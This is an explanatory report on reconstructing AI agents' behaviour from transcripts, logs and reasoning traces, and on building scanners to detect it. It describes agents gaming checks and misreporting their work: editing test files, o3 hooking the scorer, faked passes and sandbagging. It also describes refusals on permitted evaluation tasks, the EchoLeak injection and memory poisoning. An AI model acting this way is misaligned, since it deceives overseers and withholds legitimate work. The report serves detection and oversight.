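# Reconstructing what AI agents did, and how, from transcripts, logs and reasoning traces

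## The records an agent leaves and the questions put to them

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over a series of steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and acting on what they return. A run may take a handful of steps or several thousand, and nobody watches all of a run that lasts for hours or days. People often learn how the agent reached its result only afterwards, by reading the record. A reconstruction is the account they write from that record of what the agent did, how and why.

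The main record is the transcript, which holds one run in order: the instructions, the model's reasoning and messages, its tool calls and the outputs that came back. Transcripts are long. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) collected 6,390 samples from agents running on nine models in 71 hacking exercises, and many of the transcripts were the length of a novel, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. Developers read transcripts to find bugs, and evaluators read them to check what a test score means. Accident investigators need them too, and *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed logging agents' inputs and outputs partly so that investigators could trace a harm to its source.

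### The layers of the record

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts: the task, the constraints, the list of tools and the conditions for stopping. The test's designer writes the task, the model's provider may add standing instructions, and the scaffold (the program around the model that assembles its prompts and runs its tools) adds more. Recovering the exact text the model received can therefore take some work, but without it a reader cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule or was never given it.

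The agent then works in a loop. At each step the model writes text, often including a chain of thought (also called a reasoning trace), which it writes to itself before it answers or acts. The step usually ends in a tool call, a request to run a command, open a page or use another program. The scaffold carries out the request and feeds the output or error message into the next step. The loop continues until the model submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or money. The sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory. Some agents start sub-agents that run their own loops, so a single job can leave several transcripts.

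The outputs are the submission and its grade. Kirgis and colleagues also want the log to include the grader's input, criteria and decision, because exact-match rules sometimes reject good answers and a language model used as a judge can give different verdicts on the same work.

Two more layers lie outside the transcript. External logs are records that other systems keep, such as network or server logs. The final state of files and systems is what the run left on disk or in a database. The server's state shows what a command did, while the transcript contains only the command and the reply to it. Investigators can also check the transcript against these outside records, which is useful because some agents have falsified tool calls in their own transcripts.

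### What is often missing

Outsiders often can't see the raw chain of thought. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells customers that the reasoning text they receive is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought", and that many of its models return no reasoning text by default. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the rest, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. An investigator outside the company may therefore have to argue about a model's motives from a summary of its reasoning.

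Long runs also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. One remedy is compaction. Anthropic's version summarises older turns and keeps the most recent ones word for word. If the log contains only the shortened version, its readers can see only a summary of the early steps.

Records can also be lost for technical reasons. Agents commonly run in a container, a closed-off software environment, and a reset can erase the record of recent steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and the nonprofit evaluator METR examined about 1,300 of their transcripts. METR also had a copy of the message board the agents had used to coordinate. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR picked 100 board messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the tool call that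 wrote each one. It found the call for 93 of them. Two of the others fell in a stretch that a container reset had erased, and the agent that sent them later mentioned in its reasoning messages it had no memory of sending. Three more were posted after the relevant transcript ended, one of them by a background process about three and a half hours after the last entry. That transcript included the command that started the process but no record of what the process did later.

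Records can also lack times. OpenAI's transcripts gave an approximate start and end but no time for each action. METR's investigators estimated the missing times by interpolating between moments when an agent happened to see a clock, for instance by running the `date` command. Against known times, the estimates had a median error of about 12 seconds, but the largest error was about nine hours, and the test over-represented stretches with frequent clock readings. Clocks on different machines may also disagree, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out, which makes the order of events across two logs uncertain.

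Finally, people delete logs. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromise an attacker plants gradually may be discovered only after that period. They also note that the Act doesn't specify fields for recording tool calls or writes to an agent's memory. There is no agreed format either, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists the best way of logging agents' actions among its open questions.

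### Four questions

"How did the agent do it?" runs together several questions that need different evidence.

The question of what happened is about events, such as which commands ran, which files changed and which servers received a connection. The evidence includes tool calls and their outputs, external logs and the final state of the system. An answer is most secure when two independent records agree.

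A reader has to work out how the recorded events fit together to tell whether the agent solved the problem, looked up the answer or interfered with the check. This requires the steps in order and the full instructions, because the same lookup may be cheating in one task and good practice in another.

Why the agent acted is harder to establish. Only the chain of thought bears on this directly, and it does not always reflect what produced the action. The degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

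No record shows what the agent would have done next if the run had continued or gone differently. A plan in the chain of thought is a hint. Running the model again from a chosen point gives better evidence, but requires access to the model. In the Hugging Face case, METR had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

An agent's finished result does not show how the agent reached it. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, an agent that fixed a bug may have understood the code or may have copied a patch from the project's version history. An agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gives the same answer as one that never considered it. A failed result also does not show whether the agent or the task was at fault. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents, and found faults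 in 25 of the 50 tasks. With those tasks removed, the average share of tasks that agents got right five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

People should write better tests, but a test's author can block only the shortcuts he or she has thought of, and stronger agents find more of them. Gomez (2026) recounts in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* that leading models cheated up to 76% of the time on ImpossibleBench, a set of tasks that nobody can pass legitimately, and that stronger models generally cheated more. Kirgis and colleagues argue that how an agent passes a test matters because the test exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, and a shortcut may not work in a different setting. How the agent reached its result also sometimes determines whether it succeeded at all.

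### A passing test

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to repair a function that calculates when a monthly subscription renews. One of the project's twelve tests fails. For a customer who signed up on 31 January, the test expects renewal on 28 February, but the function returns 3 March. The agent rewrites the function twice and gets the same failure both times. It then opens the test file, changes the expected date to 3 March and runs the tests again. All twelve pass, and the agent reports that it has fixed the bug.

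Reward hacking means getting a good score by a route the task's designers did not intend. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses a narrower term, test-oracle tampering, for changes to anything used to judge correctness, including tests, expected outputs and stored reference files.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Twelve of twelve tests pass | Whether the function works |
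| Final message | The agent reported a fix | Whether there was one |
| Tool calls and outputs | Two failed repairs, an edit to the test file, a passing run | Whether the agent took the expected date for a mistake |
| Chain of thought | Perhaps "easiest to change the date", perhaps "the test is wrong" | Whether the stated reason was the operative one |
| File system | One altered line in the test file; a function that still returns 3 March | What altered the line, and why |

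Both versions of the reasoning are plausible, and the edit is the same in both. Some date software does give 3 March as one month after 31 January, so the agent could have misjudged the test without trying to cheat.

The records can also contradict one another. If the test file has changed but no tool call in the transcript edits it, a script the agent ran for another purpose may have rewritten it, a colleague may have edited it, or the edit may have been in a stretch lost to a reset. If the transcript shows the edit but the file on disk is intact, the agent may have restored the original after the passing run, and a check that compares only the first and last state of the file will miss this. A final message can also claim a pass when the transcript contains no passing run. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, puts such claims in their own category and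 does not count them by themselves as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a model judge to sort the reasoning beside a faked pass by whether it acknowledges the trick, disguises it as something proper (such as a security measure) or hides it altogether, in which case only the code, tool calls or files can reveal it.

Gomez's experiment shows how much the layers differ in real runs. It used *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that puts a problem statement, a solution file, some test cases and a test script in one folder. The agent can edit all of these, but there are further test cases that it does not know about. Gomez picked nine problems with faulty checks and gave them to eight models, with two detectors in place. One was a language model that read the final code but not the tool calls, so it could not see an edit to the tests.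 The other compared digital fingerprints of the test files before and after the run.

The fingerprints exposed 95 runs with edited test files in the main experiment. The agent's solution was correct in 70 of them. In ten it was wrong but passed the altered tests, and the other fifteen were either wrong without passing or impossible to decide. Gomez counts all 95 as reward hacking because the definition concerns the act, though someone who cares only about false passes would count ten. Agents disclosed the edit in the submitted answer in only three of the 95 runs, so anyone who read only those answers would have missed nearly all of the edits. Agents revealed more in their reasoning and code comments. Among 103 runs with edited tests and a correct solution (the 70, plus 33 from a side experiment), a classifier found the agent voicing some concern about the tests in 68. These proportions are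 weak evidence about agents in general, because two Gemini models made 85 of the 95 edits and every problem had a defective check.

### From events to causes

Once investigators know what an agent did, they usually want to know what to fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers a framework for this, modelled on the methods aviation investigators use to trace an accident from an individual error back to the organisation behind it. The framework sorts causes into three kinds.

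System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffold. Contextual factors come from the particular use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information reached it. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. Ezell and colleagues stress that this last category describes flaws in observable behaviour and does not assume a humanlike mind. System and contextual factors bring about cognitive errors, which lead most directly to the harm.

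In the subscription case, training that rewarded passing tests would be a system factor, and permission to write to the test file a contextual one. The cognitive error would be a failure of understanding if the agent misread the expected date as a mistake, or a bad choice if it put the score ahead of a working function. Locking the test file would prevent the edit in both cases, but it would not correct the misunderstanding, and an agent seeking the score might look for another way to get it.

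To test such hypotheses, the framework asks for three bodies of information:

- Activity logs of every component, with prompts, outside material such as web pages, reasoning traces, actions, timestamps and identifiers.
- System documentation and access, including the exact model version, a log of recent changes, settings such as random seeds and, in serious cases, access to the model itself so that investigators can re-run the incident.
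- Tool information, covering versions, permissions, errors and the tool's state before and after the agent used it.

Ezell and colleagues consider reasoning traces and the record of actions relevant to all three kinds of cause, and a user's prompt relevant only to contextual causes. Because much of this material is private, they separate what belongs in an incident report, with redactions, from what developers should keep and provide on request.

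Their test case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions make the assistant leak confidential data. Public advisories described what happened, but not in enough detail to show whether the model had failed to tell the hidden commands from a user's request, or had told them apart and complied anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace to find out, and would also need the change log to judge Microsoft's repair.

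Ezell and colleagues concede that the framework relies on developers' goodwill where no regulation applies, that many companies keep logs only briefly, and that no secure channel exists for sharing them. The framework also leaves gaps when an attacker is involved. To fill them, Pustozerova and colleagues would also record reads from and writes to the agent's memory, the delegation of work from one agent to another, and the messages between agents. A false note that an attacker plants in an agent's memory may take effect weeks later in a different run, and the transcript of that run may not show where the note came from.

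## Reading transcripts by hand

The simplest way to reconstruct a run from these records is for a person to read them. Evaluators do this even when they plan to automate the work later, because they can't write a search for a behaviour nobody has noticed. Many failures also raise no error. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found the share to be about 75%. In these cases the systems returned plausible but unusable answers, and the fault showed only when someone inspected the output.

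### Choosing runs

Nobody can read thousands of transcripts, so readers have to choose which ones to read. A random sample is best for estimating how common a behaviour is, but it may contain few of the interesting runs, so readers usually add some that look odd. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests looking at very high and very low scores, tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, runs that ended in a tool error or hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. It is also worth checking agents that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. Readers should read some transcripts in full. For others, the beginning and end may be enough, or about five turns on either side of an interesting moment.

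METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR's staff looked for reward hacking by starting from high scores. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, they read the runs with anomalously good results and found cheating in three families of tasks. They then read every run in those families and found far more cheating, because many attempts had failed and so hadn't scored high. Starting from high scores doesn't work on METR's HCAST tasks, where scores can't exceed one and an honest solution gets the same mark as a dishonest one. For those tasks, METR had a language model flag suspicious runs for people to review.

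### From notes to a codebook

On a first pass, readers write down whatever seems to matter and name the behaviours that recur. They later turn these names into a codebook, a list of labels with definitions and examples that other people can apply. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory because researchers draw the categories from the material instead of choosing them beforehand.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied five systems in which several agents work together on a task, such as a simulated software company. Six expert annotators worked on more than 150 transcripts, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. They labelled the places where something went wrong, compared each new label with the existing ones, and continued until further transcripts produced nothing new. The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three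 categories. The first covers poor specification and system design, as when an agent ignores its assigned role. The second covers breakdowns between agents, as when one withholds information that another needs. The third covers verification and stopping, and includes agents that finish too early or check their work badly.

Different readers could have categorized these failures differently. An earlier workshop version, *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, had 18 failure modes in four categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fit two of three new failures into MAST, but the third, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint, had no clean match.

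Newer codebooks are narrower. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers only communication failures and allows several labels per run, because causes often interact. It draws on runs that ended in a wrong answer. This makes it hard to tell whether a labelled behaviour caused the failure, since the same behaviour may be just as common in runs that succeeded.

### Whether two readers agree

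To test a codebook, two or more people label the same runs separately and compare the results. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure when a behaviour is rare, because two readers who nearly always answer "no" will match most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected by chance if each reader kept the same totals of "yes" and "no" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected by chance.

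In an invented example, two readers decide for each of 50 transcripts whether the agent gave up early.

| | Reader B: gave up | Reader B: did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader A: gave up | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reader A: did not | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 8 | 42 | 50 |

The two readers match on 6 + 38 = 44 transcripts, so p_o is 0.88. Reader A answers "gave up" 20% of the time and reader B 16%, so p_e is (0.20 × 0.16) + (0.80 × 0.84) = 0.704. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. If reader A had answered "did not" every time without opening a transcript, the two would have matched on 84% of the runs, but kappa would have been zero.

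Cemri and colleagues follow a convention that treats kappa values above 0.8 as strong agreement. When three annotators applied the initial list of labels to five transcripts, their kappa was only 0.24. They then split, merged, redefined and deleted labels until they agreed on every label in those five transcripts. Their kappa averaged 0.92 on five new transcripts and 0.84 on another five.

Using new transcripts each time was a sensible precaution, but the annotators had just spent a round arguing over what the labels meant. The later scores therefore reflect agreement among these three people, and a newcomer with only the written codebook might do worse. Ten transcripts is also a small test. Most of the published counts came from a model judge, which applied the finished codebook to the rest of the collection, so the reported shares (37% of failures in specification and design, 31% in each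 of the other two categories) depend largely on its labels.

Expert readers do not always reach such agreement. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged, among other things, whether agents that had to pool information had established common ground, for instance by confirming a count before relying on it. Agreement on this was 0.398 by Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two readers. A low figure can mean that the definition is vague or that the runs are ambiguous, and the readers have to review the cases they disagreed on to find out which. For subjective labels, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends several raters who know neither the automated labels nor the result the researcher expects.

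### Failures that were refusals

AISI combined hand reading with automated counts in its study of the 6,390 hacking transcripts. In each exercise, the agent had to find and submit a secret string called a flag. The models came from two unnamed developers, and each model had ten attempts at every exercise. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the exercises at least once.

People read only a sample of failed runs, from ten of the exercises, and noticed that models failed in different ways. Model A4 wavered between approaches, B1 repeated the same tool calls, and B2 and B3 became wordy and incoherent. Three models tended to try for a while and then declare the task impossible, ask the user for help or stop calling tools. B4 refused outright and typed its refusals into the tool for submitting flags.

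AISI then used programs to measure how common these patterns were. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A keyword search found a similar apology in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. To detect the subtler habit of giving up, AISI used a language model, GPT-4.1, to check individual messages from a subset of runs. B1, B2 and B3 declared the task unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do in between 20% and 60% of the messages checked.

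These findings changed the meaning of B4's score, because many of its failures were runs in which it had not tried. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 was able to solve those tasks. The study also found that developer A's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high", which may have been a fault in the set-up. AISI did not report scores with these problems fixed, so nobody knows how much the original results understated the models' ability.

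In the worked example in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, people reading transcripts to investigate unexpectedly low scores on hacking tasks found agents calling key steps "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught only a few cases, because models worded their refusals differently and some used none of those words. Refusals by one model, B4, were easy to count because it kept repeating the same sentence.

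### Passes that the agent had not earned

Reading transcripts can also show that a success should count for less. Hamin and Edelman (2025), of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched old test logs for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. This definition depends on the evaluator's intent, as CAISI's *Background* explains, so a reader does not have to decide whether the agent knew it was doing something wrong.

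CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a review of logs that were too numerous to read by hand. Three language models scored each transcript against a list of known tricks, and people then checked every reported case in which cheating had produced a pass.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
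| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the models may have missed cases. The figures also leave out failed attempts, which were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none succeeded.

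In one CVE-Bench run, gpt-4o had to use a particular software flaw to send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an unending stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so it recorded a success. The command in the transcript shows that this success is no evidence that gpt-4o could exploit the flaw.

CAISI also found fault with its own instructions. It had not told agents to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench, or not to look up answers to Cybench tasks online. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* sets out the rules it added. So "cheating" in the older runs means that the measurement was flawed, and the agent may not have broken any rule it was given.

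METR's examples from OpenAI's o3 are harder to excuse. In one, METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model's code searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step the scorer needed to time the work, so the program appeared to run almost infinitely fast. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs by an early version of o3. The rate was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench, where agents could see the whole scoring function, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run.

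The transcripts alone did not show whether o3 had misunderstood what METR wanted, so METR asked it. When shown its plan for the graphics task, o3 answered ten times out of ten that the plan did not follow the user's intention, though on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt of a different task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives o3's cheating rate on that task as 80% with the original wording and 95% when the prompt asked for methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per wording, the difference is three runs and could easily be chance, but the request clearly did not stop the cheating.

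METR had not seen o3's raw chain of thought in these runs. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR supplied a classifier, which OpenAI ran on some of 2,752 past queries. METR's staff then read the 15 highest-scoring cases and ten random others. The hidden reasoning closely resembled the strategy o3 described in its visible output. That is reassuring about these cases, but 25 examples, most chosen because they looked like cheating, can't show how often o3 cheated without writing about it.

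The problem persists in later models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some unrelated to coding, and found that all the models exploited flaws in how the tasks were specified.

### A grader that failed when the attack worked

CVE-Bench can also fail to give agents credit they deserve. Penetrify, a security vendor, examined its own runs on the benchmark and found that some graders broke when an attack disrupted the server. A strong attack that kills processes or takes a service offline can also make the grading program crash or hang. For one flaw, in a program called lollms, the grader returned an empty result in two independent runs. Penetrify argues that these errors mostly affect the most capable agents, because weak attacks leave the grader intact.

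Penetrify has a commercial interest in showing that its agent is better than its score, and it does not offer a corrected figure. But readers can check its explanation for each run by comparing the agent's last commands with the grader's output.

### What readers miss

Reading transcripts by hand is slow. Many of AISI's transcripts ran to more than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one of that length takes 40 minutes to read, so 6,390 of them would take about 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Code and tool output take longer to read than prose. Software such as Docent and Inspect Scout makes transcripts easier to search, but someone still has to judge what they contain.

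Reading a small sample saves time but is likely to miss rare behaviour. CAISI found successful cheating in 0.3% of runs on Cybench. At that rate, a random sample of 100 transcripts has about a 74% chance of containing none, and a reader would need around 1,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Choosing suspicious runs to read finds more cases, but it can't show how common they are. METR (2025) assembled MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts for testing automated monitors. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand and confirmed unprompted reward hacking in 103. METR warns against using such counts to measure how often agents cheat, since it found the runs through odd scores, keywords such as "exploit" and "hack", and some automated classification. It also estimates that 6% of the 8,229 unreviewed runs, nearly 500, are wrongly labeled "benign".

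The way readers search for cases also affects which ones they find. METR compared its search for high scores with its model-based search on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It found five cases of reward hacking in total, only two of which appeared in both searches. METR concluded that its totals might be well below the true number.

Readers can see what an agent did in a transcript and still not know how to classify it. On one METR task, agents often wrote code to read the answers, wrongly assuming they had access to them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the habit might have come from training, but acknowledged that it's unclear whether trying to read answers that don't exist is cheating.

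Readers also tend to accept the agent's own explanation, since it is often the only one in the transcript. One agent in METR's collection reported that despite "extensive efforts" it could not reach the required 90% accuracy, and blamed limits on computing time. But it had used only about half of its allowance of tokens (the units in which models process text), and both people and other models had completed the task. A reader who relied on the final message would have blamed the task. To check the agent's account, a reader needed the token count and the results of other runs.

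The same difficulty affects searches for cheating. METR's reviewers found reward hacking easy to recognise when the agent described its strategy, but otherwise they sometimes had to know the task well and read the code closely. Collections of confirmed cases therefore probably overrepresent agents that described what they were doing. CAISI found that its model reviewers made far fewer false accusations on hacking tasks once they had the intended solution, and a human reader new to a task is likely to need it too.

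Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, may leave no sign in a transcript. METR looked for severe unprompted cases and found none, so it had to instruct a model to sandbag to get examples. METR expects that a capable agent could imitate a weaker one and produce a transcript that looks like an honest failure. To detect this, investigators might have to compare the agent's results across many tasks for failures that don't fit its other work.

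## How automated transcript tools work

When there are too many transcripts to read, evaluators write programs called scanners that check each transcript for a defined behaviour. Some scanners match text patterns. Others give the transcript and a set of written criteria to a language model, which acts as the judge.

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, by staff of AISI, CAISI, METR and four other organisations, describes how to build a scanner. The steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, prepare a database of logs, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. Much of this work uses two tools, Inspect Scout and Docent. Inspect Scout, which AISI and the software developer Meridian Labs built, is a free code library for writing, checking and running scanners. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, began as a web tool for exploring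 transcripts, and can also group what it finds and re-run an agent from an altered step.

### From a question to a signal

In the paper's worked example, agents tested on Cybench had refused parts of hacking tasks. To check whether they could trust the low scores, the researchers first wrote down the set-up: 40 exercises, ten runs of each, up to 2.5 million tokens per run and no limit on the number of answers an agent could submit. Such details affect how to interpret a transcript. For example, an agent with unlimited submissions loses nothing by guessing.

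The researchers then built a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models and 15 hacking challenges. They removed empty and incomplete runs and checked that every model had the same number of attempts. Removing incomplete runs made sense for this question, but someone investigating crashes would need to keep them. Preparation is also the time to add information that the transcripts lack, such as each challenge's intended solution.

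Meridian Labs' *Transcripts* explains that Scout stores each transcript's messages and events with the task, model, settings, score, running time, number of tokens and any error or limit that ended the run. A researcher can therefore select all the runs by one company's models that hit a token limit, without opening any transcripts. Scout reads logs from Inspect, AISI's testing framework, and according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* it can also import records from Claude Code and several commercial logging services.

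After reading some transcripts by hand, the researchers replace a broad question such as "why did the agent fail?", which a program can't search for, with one that has a visible signal. For example, a program can find a missing tool by searching for "command not found", the error the command line prints. The signal may appear in one message, in a whole transcript or only in a comparison across many transcripts, as when agents with longer reasoning succeed more often. The paper advises checking for faults in the environment first, since an agent that lacks the right tools can appear to lack skill.

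### Text patterns and model judges

Text patterns work best on program output such as error messages, because the wording is fixed. Scout's example "command not found" scanner searches only tool outputs and returns the message, the missing command and the tool the agent used. It takes almost no compute to run and gives the same result every time.

Agents' own words vary more, so Cybench replaced its keyword search with a model judge. A judge needs at least one model call per transcript, and its answers are less consistent. The paper suggests running patterns and judges side by side and reading the transcripts where they disagree.

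Scout builds the judge's prompt from a template, which Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* prints in full. The program numbers the messages, marks where the transcript begins and ends, adds the researcher's question, and asks for an explanation that cites message numbers, followed by an answer in a fixed format. Clear boundaries matter because a judge sometimes continues the agent's task instead of grading the agent's work, as happened in the Cybench study. When a judge refuses to grade a transcript, Scout tries again, up to three times by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*.

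Citations help people catch a judge reporting things that are not in the transcript. Scout turns each cited message number into a link, so a person can open the message and check it. The links only help if someone checks them, because a judge can cite a real message that does not support its answer. Asking the judge for its explanation before its grade also helps researchers find confusing instructions, because they can see how it applied the criteria.

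For more complicated answers, the researcher defines a set of fields, such as a label, a count and an explanation, and the judge must fill them in as structured data. Scout rejects an answer that does not match these fields and prompts the judge again. Docent uses the same method and can require citations for any text field.

The form of the answer affects its reliability. Judges scoring on a scale tend to use only a few values, and judges comparing two transcripts may favour one because of its position. The paper reports, from informal experience, that yes-or-no answers may be more reliable than counts. It also recommends including an "other" category in any list of labels so that the judge can report unexpected cases.

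Researchers also have to check what information the judge receives. By default, Scout removes system messages, so the judge cannot detect when an agent broke a rule that appears only there. Docent hides metadata, such as the run's score, unless the researcher includes it. Hiding the score could prevent a judge from reporting a nonexistent fault just because the run failed, but a judge looking for unearned passes needs the score.

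### Transcripts that are too long for the judge

Since March 2026, Scout has automatically split transcripts that exceed the judge's context window (the most text it can process at once), according to the release notes from Meridian Labs (2026). Scout cuts the transcript into segments that fill at most 80% of the window, runs the judge on each with the same question, and merges the answers. Message numbers continue from one segment to the next, so each citation points to only one place in the run.

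The rule for merging results from separate segments can determine the final result. The table applies the defaults in Meridian Labs' *Multi Agent* to an invented transcript with five segments. The agent refuses in the first segment and works normally in the other four.

| Form of answer | Default rule | Merged result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Yes if any segment gets a yes | Refusal |
| One label | The most common label | No refusal |
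| Several labels | Every label that any segment received | Refusal |
| Severity from 0 to 10 | The mean | 2, from scores of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 |
| Structured fields | The last segment's answer | No refusal |
| Free text | A model combines the answers | Depends on the model |

The refusal scanner in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* uses structured fields, so if Scout had to split a transcript, the default rule would drop an early refusal when the agent later complied. Counts have a similar problem because the mean gives errors per segment, while a researcher probably wants the total, and Scout has no built-in rule for adding. Users can choose a different rule or write their own.

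No merging rule helps when the evidence is spread over several segments. If an agent makes a promise in the first segment and breaks it in the fourth, a judge that reads one segment at a time may find nothing wrong in either. Removing irrelevant messages can sometimes make the whole run fit in one segment. Docent also lets researchers select a window, such as three messages on either side of an error, and keeps the original message numbers.

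Scout also divides runs with several agents, arranging the events in a tree with the main agent at the root and its sub-agents as branches. It then scans each agent's conversation separately and returns a result for each. A researcher can set how many levels of the tree to include. Scout skips helpers that answer a single request, such as a program that writes a title for the session. If a long run went through compaction, Scout by default reconstructs the full conversation from the event log, but a researcher can ask for only the part after the last compaction.

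Scanning the agents separately makes it clear which one did what, but it could hide behaviour that involves several of them. Suppose one agent asks another for "the expected outputs", and the second copies them from the answer file without knowing what they are for. Neither conversation contains the whole scheme, so a researcher would need a custom scanner that reads both. In Docent, one run can hold several transcripts, and a judge can read them together if they fit in its context window.

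### Turning a vague behaviour into a procedure

People can often recognise cheating but struggle to define it. They also disagree about what counts as sycophancy, as Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann points out in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. Model judges add another difficulty because they tend to apply criteria literally and can give a phrase more weight than its author intended.

Docent has a rubric refinement agent, a language model that helps the researcher write the criteria (the rubric). The researcher describes the behaviour in ordinary words, and the agent samples some transcripts, then drafts a step-by-step decision procedure and questions about unclear cases. If the researcher has already labelled transcripts, the agent uses disagreements between those labels and the judge's answers to suggest changes. For a rubric on cheating in a software repair task, the questions might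 include whether it counts as cheating to look at a later version of the code when the instructions did not forbid it, and whether it counts if the agent doing the repair found the official fix but wrote its own. The researcher has to answer these questions because the answers depend on what the test is for.

The same process works without special software. Suppose a company wants to know how often its coding agent claims to have tested its work when it has not. An engineer starts with one question for the judge:

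> Did the agent say that it had tested its work without testing it?

The engineer labels 40 transcripts by hand and finds ten true cases. The judge flags nine transcripts, six of them correctly. The judge's precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 6/9, or 67%. Its recall, the share of true cases that it found, is 6/10, or 60%.

In one false positive, the agent reported that all checks had passed. The judge found no command with "test" in its name and flagged the run, but the agent had run `make check`, which runs the tests in this project. In one false negative, the agent ran the tests successfully, then rewrote a function and reported that its work was tested. The judge accepted this because the tests had run, although the agent hadn't tested the rewritten function.

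To fix the false positive, the engineer has to define testing. The false negative shows that the order of events matters too. The revised wording is a procedure:

1. Find any statement in the agent's final message that it tested the work or that the tests pass, and cite it. If there is none, answer NO CLAIM.
2. Find the last command that ran the code in question. Count any command that ran it, whatever its name, including one from a sub-agent. Reading the code does not count.
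3. If part of the record is missing and could contain such a command or its result, answer UNCLEAR.
4. If no such command exists, if its output shows a failure, or if the agent changed the code afterwards, answer UNSUPPORTED and cite the evidence.
5. Otherwise, answer SUPPORTED.

On the same 40 transcripts, the judge now marks ten as UNSUPPORTED, nine of them correctly, so precision and recall are both 90%. In the remaining false positive, the agent corrected a spelling mistake in a comment after the tests had passed. The engineer could add an exception for changes that can't affect how the code runs, but each exception makes the procedure longer and harder to apply.

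These scores overstate how well the new wording works because the engineer wrote it to fit these transcripts. A fair test needs new transcripts. The procedure is also unsuitable for a judge that receives only one segment at a time, because the tests and the later change may fall in different segments. The engineer could give the judge only the tool calls, their outputs and the final message, which might fit in one context window.

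### Checking the scanner against people

To validate a scanner, researchers compare its answers with human labels on a sample of transcripts. The sample should include runs that passed and failed, every label the scanner can give, and cases where the judge was unsure. It should also include transcripts the scanner did not flag, because only those can reveal missed cases. If a behaviour is very rare, researchers can first run a broader scanner. For example, to find agents that looked up answers online, they can flag all internet use and then read the flagged runs.

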